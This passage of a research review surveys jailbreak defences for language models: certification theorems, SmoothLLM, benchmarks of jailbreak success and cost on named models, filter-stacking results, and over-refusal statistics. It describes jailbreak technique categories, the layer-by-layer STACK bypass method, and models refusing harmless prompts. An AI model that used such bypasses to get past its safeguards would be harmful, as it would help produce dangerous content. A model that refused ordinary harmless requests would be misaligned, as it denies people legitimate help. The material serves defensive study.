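If *α* is exactly zero, the odds of the bad source start at zero and stay there, because zero times any finite number is zero. In the formula for the prompt's length, log 1/*α* grows without limit as *α* approaches zero, so no finite prompt would be long enough. Wolf and colleagues' definition therefore requires *α* to be positive.

Training alone is unlikely to make the probability of a harmful text exactly zero, because language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. But this doesn't mean that an attacker can get the model to produce the text.

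Even if the shop's bot has never had the discount code, it could print the right eight characters by luck. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, the bot is a mixture with a tiny weight on a source that always writes the correct code. As the theorem predicts, a prompt that repeated the code several times would make the bot write as this source does, but only a customer who already had the code could write that prompt.

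Data filtering benefits from the same limitation, since no prompt can make a model recall a fact it never learned. A prompt can more easily bring out a willingness to help with harmful requests, because anyone can write a few sentences in the voice of a reckless assistant without knowing the facts that were filtered out. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for safety training than for data filtering.

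### A certificate against added text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for erase-and-check, a filtering method that protects against an attacker who adds up to *d* tokens to a harmful request. In the simplest case, the attacker adds them at the end, as an adversarial suffix. The procedure checks the whole prompt with an ordinary filter, then erases up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, checking again after each. If the filter flags any of these *d* + 1 versions, the procedure blocks the prompt.

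The proof is short. If the attacker added five tokens, the version with five tokens erased is the original request. A filter that catches the original request will therefore catch the attack too, whatever the five tokens were. For a set of harmful requests, this gives

share caught with any suffix of up to *d* tokens ≥ share the filter catches without a suffix.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the filter works, because the procedure erases whatever suffix the attacker chooses. Few detection results cover adaptive attackers so completely.

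Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter and set *d* to 20. The filter caught 92% of plain harmful requests, so the procedure was guaranteed to catch at least 92% of them with any suffix of up to 20 tokens added. The procedure also let through 97% of safe prompts. DistilBERT, a smaller classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 harmful requests in its test and let through 98% of safe prompts. Without the erasing, suffixes optimised against DistilBERT got every harmful request past it.

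The extra checks create more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, including shortened ones. With *d* = 20 there are 21 checks, and a single false alarm blocks the prompt. If the errors are independent, the procedure blocks

1 − 0.999^21 ≈ 2.1%

of harmless prompts. The true rate is probably lower, since a filter tends to make the same mistake on nearly identical texts. Protection against 500 added tokens, enough for a fairly long role-play, would need 501 checks and could block up to about 39% of harmless prompts under the same assumption.

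The number of checks rises much faster if the attacker can add text anywhere. For one block of up to 20 tokens at an unknown place in a 100-token prompt, the procedure needs about 1,800 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 separate tokens through the prompt, it needs more than 10^20. Kumar and colleagues tested the scattered case with up to six tokens, which took DistilBERT about 28 seconds per prompt. They also tried faster versions that check only some of the possibilities, but these lack the guarantee.

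The certificate covers only text that the attacker adds to a request the filter already recognises as harmful. If the attacker rewords the request or splits it across several conversations, no amount of erasing will recover the original.

### Random changes to the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of many adversarial suffixes. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends them all to the model. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. If each of ten changed copies has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, the attack fails with a probability of 99.4%.

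The formula behind this figure is exact, but the chance for each copy comes from an assumption that Robey and colleagues call *k*-instability. Under this assumption, a suffix always stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed, and always works otherwise. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, under which an attack with *k* or more changed characters still has a small chance of working. Researchers have to estimate this chance from known attacks, so a new attack that tolerates changed characters could make the estimate wrong.

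### What the theorems leave possible

None of these theorems shows that an ordinary chatbot must have short jailbreaks that look innocent. Ball and colleagues' prompts look innocent, but they work only on a model with a special decoder. Wolf and colleagues' prompts don't need the decoder, but they resemble the writing of a badly behaved source, and a filter could check for that resemblance.

The mixture formula suggests how well an ideal filter could do. If *α* is one in a million, a prompt gives the bad source an even chance only when *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) reaches about a million. A filter that blocked every prompt with a ratio at or above that threshold would stop all such prompts. It would block no more than about one in a million texts from the good source, because the average of the ratio over those texts is at most 1.

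Nobody can build this exact filter, because nobody knows how to separate the two sources in a real model. A toxicologist's questions might also look more like the bad source's writing than the good one's. Still, Wolf and colleagues' theorem is not a reason to give up on filters. It is a bigger problem for a developer who relies on safety training alone than for one who also checks prompts.

The impossibility results also concern filters that never fail. They don't limit how far a provider can reduce a filter's failure rate against attacks that people can actually find, or increase the hours it takes to find one.

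Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat harmful output as a computer security problem and to rely more on access controls and user monitoring than on better classifiers. CaMeL can offer a guarantee partly because its interpreter checks where data came from rather than what it means. At the extreme, a system could return only answers approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a large lookup table, which would be easier to secure but much less useful than a chatbot.

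## Tests that run the same attacks against several defences

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks and models of their own choosing, so a defence with a 5% attack success rate in one paper may be weaker than one with a 20% rate in another. A few groups have run one set of attacks against several models or filters under the same conditions. They found that some leading models cost more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as others, and that combined filters miss fewer attacks than single filters, though more than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

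### FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe building the jailbreaks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, for instance inside a document with gaps for the model to fill. Another 21 support the request with additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 disguise the text or turn it into an image, and six are follow-up messages.

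These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They then tested the combinations on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they worked in three rounds:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it succeeded on at least half.
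2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The cost is the estimated price of finding one by random search.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Estimated cost |
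|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations and more than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. For cyberattacks alone, the estimated cost fell to $24, partly because testing one domain takes fewer queries than testing five. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report requires success in only one. None of the expert's combinations was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

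The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten pairings of a domain with Grok or Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert did better by concentrating on a few effective techniques.

Newer or more capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 resisted biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many universal jailbreaks in the other domains. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none. In AISI's tests, Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

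### How the graders affect the count

Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an attack counted as successful only if its answer passed all three. The researchers compared the graders' results with human labels on 600 answers. The graders wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

If the graders' misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 would get credit for about 55, just above the 54 needed to count as universal. In biology, where the graders missed about a third of successes, it would get credit for only 48. The graders probably miss borderline answers more often, so the effect may be smaller. Still, Grok 4.5's good result in biology may partly reflect strict grading.

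Timm and colleagues don't think these errors change the ranking, because the graders missed similar shares of successes for Grok and Gemini. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a universal jailbreak's success rate may overstate how much useful help an attacker gets from it.

### Attacks that learn from each refusal

FAR.AI left out iterative attacks, which change after each response from the model. Such attacks need a separate search against the live model, and the researchers lacked the resources to do this for so many combinations and requests. They acknowledge that iterative attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave similarly says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible one.

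The leaderboard can therefore show that Grok 4.5 is easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, but it can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 figure is a poor guide to what a more sophisticated attacker would spend. AISI's automated search needed only about $330 in queries to get past the classifiers on the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, not counting months of development. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including both detectors and methods that change the model or its prompt, and adaptive attackers beat most of them.

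Even for fixed attacks, finding nothing in 1,000 random tries leaves considerable uncertainty. If a share *q* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them all would be

(1 − *q*)^1000.

This is 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. Among 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a high share less likely, but they can't rule out a few rare jailbreaks.

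### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also used these attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets it to give practical help with cyberattacks or weapons that could kill many people. FAR.AI argues that any leading developer can meet the standard, because other developers already use the necessary defences and have described them publicly. It recommends monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and activations, filtering prompts and answers independently, and testing combinations of attacks.

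FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Developers might then train their models specifically against the 67 techniques, and those models could pass with little protection against other attacks. FAR.AI plans to update the attacks over time and warns that even a model that passes may not be secure.

The leaderboard covers only models that companies run on their own servers. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports much worse results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard.

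### Newer models in Gray Swan's tests

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, includes models released since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan runs public jailbreak competitions and uses attacks from them in its benchmarks. The table gives the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column gives the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of at least one success with chemical weapons, assuming attempts are independent.

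| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance (chemical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 12 |

A single successful attack is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI, which found none for an earlier OpenAI model. But they show that leading models still sometimes give harmful answers under attack.

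The assumption of independence is also doubtful. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded.

Some of the unsuccessful participants may have given up after a few messages, which would explain part of the difference. But the successful quarter averaged 133 successes each, so skill probably matters a great deal. The average success rate of attacks on a model may greatly understate the risk from an expert and overstate the risk from a beginner. Success rates in the competition also varied widely by model, from 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super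 VL.

### Refusals by the model or by a filter

A chatbot's refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. The difference matters most for open models, which anyone can run without a filter. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduces an index that scores models higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their makers' own services, but runs open models itself without safety classifiers.

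This reflects what an attacker would face in each case. It also means a closed model's higher score may come from better training, a better filter or both. The index is therefore more useful for choosing a service than for comparing training methods.

*RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 models on identical biology prompts, offers some evidence on where refusals come from. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere. The same safety-policy code accompanied 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, so the researchers attribute them to the service rather than to the model's weights.

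A model that refuses nearly all dangerous prompts may also refuse many harmless ones. The *RefusalBench* page by appliedscientific identifies nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark scores a model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on dangerous ones, so Grok scored at least 92 points and Kimi at most nine.

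FAR.AI's results for the later Grok 4.5 suggest that a model that judges plain requests well can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, every model FAR.AI tested refused almost all the chemical and explosives requests. The models differed widely only when the researchers disguised the requests.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives a clearer example of separate layers of defence. OpenAI let SecureBio test versions of one model with the outer biology classifiers on and off. With them off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, while versions with all the production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests even without the classifiers.

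The filter had compensated for the model's failure, as a second layer should. It could also have hidden the failure from anyone who tested only the complete product. Developers therefore need to test the layers separately as well as together.

### CASCADE's combinations of filters

Luo and Han designed CASCADE to find out which defences work well together. They began with 19 single-message attacks and 15 defences. To compare the attacks fairly, they set a fixed number of attempts per request for each type, between 5 and 80.

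The most effective attack on undefended models was SeqBreak, which disguises the harmful request. Within 36 attempts, it succeeded on 98 of 100 requests with GPT-4o and 60 with Claude Sonnet 4. When the same requests were sent plainly, 8 succeeded with GPT-4o and 6 with Claude Sonnet 4. Older jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character did worse than plain requests on both models, probably because developers have trained models to resist them.

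Luo and Han then chose five effective attacks and tested them against combinations of defences. They used the older models Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because, in pilot runs, the newest models blocked nearly every attack even without added defences. The table shows the average percentage reduction in the share of requests for which an attack worked. Usefulness is the change in how often a judge preferred a model's answers over a reference model's when both were given ordinary instructions.

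| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on prompts | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| PromptGuard on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| PromptGuard, WildGuard and OSS on prompts | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Best pair of methods that modify the prompt | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | −7.4% |
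| PromptGuard and OSS on prompts, Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% |

PromptGuard, WildGuard, OSS and Llama Guard are guard models. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary instructions in this test, but it flagged every harmless prompt in Xin and colleagues' test, where the prompts were about dangerous subjects. A filter's effect on users can therefore depend heavily on what they ask about.

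Combining guard models generally helped, but modifying the prompt did little. Two methods that add an optimised defensive string each reduced attack success by only about 2%, and one of them lowered usefulness by 16.3%. The best pair of methods reduced attack success by 30.5% when applied in one order, but only 21.9% in the other. Adding a third method to the weaker order increased the reduction to 27.6%, but also increased the loss of usefulness from 9.7% to 17.6%.

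Three filters on the prompt stopped attacks almost as well as two on the prompt and two on the answer, but the split arrangement reduced the model's usefulness less.

Luo and Han's most secure combination added a prompt modification and a third answer guard to the split arrangement. It reduced attack success by 97.4%, but its guard models had 43 billion parameters in total, and it added about two seconds to each answer, compared with half a second for the split arrangement. An organisation with limited computer memory could check only the prompt, using PromptGuard and WildGuard, which together have about 7 billion parameters.

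These combinations also worked on newer, smaller models. On GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most secure combination reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3%, respectively. It blocked 7.6% and 8.0% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, whereas the undefended models blocked none. The PromptGuard and WildGuard pair blocked only 1.2% of these prompts, but reduced attack success less.

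The results probably overstate how well the combinations would resist a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose their five attacks because these attacks worked on undefended models, so they weren't adapted to the filters. The tests also left out longer conversations, which helped human testers get past circuit breakers.

### When layers miss the same attacks

Stacking safeguards, often called defence in depth, works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the chance that an attack passes all three is

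0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If they all fail on the same attacks, the chance is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

CASCADE's results roughly show where real filters fall between these extremes. PromptGuard alone leaves 46.0% of the original attack success, and OSS alone leaves 29.9%. If their errors were independent, using both would leave 13.8%, but the measured figure was 17.7%. The table gives the same comparison for other combinations.

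| Filters | Independent errors | Measured | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and OSS on prompts | 13.8% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 9.6% | 16.3% | 29.2% |
| All four filters | 1.3% | 5.4% | 29.2% |

The measured results are closer to independence than to complete overlap, but with all four filters in place, attacks still succeed about four times as often as independence would predict. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies averages over several attacks and two models. Cunningham and colleagues' probe and classifier also tended to make different mistakes, which supports the idea that layering defences can add a lot of protection.

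Even a small shared weakness can dominate the total. Suppose 1% of attacks fool all three layers, and each layer misses about 9.1% of the rest independently. Each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss about

1% + 99% × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%.

This is more than ten times the 0.1% for fully independent layers. Improving one layer's performance on the other 99% of attacks would hardly help. An adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to look for that 1%, so tests with fixed attacks may seriously understate the overlap such an attacker could exploit.

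FAR.AI's page on *model evaluation* describes STACK, an attack that gets past a series of filters one layer at a time. If three independent layers each let through 10% of attempts, getting past all three at once takes an average of 1,000 attempts. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and a trick that beats one layer keeps working while they search for a way past the next, they need about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. A provider can make this harder by returning the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocks the request.
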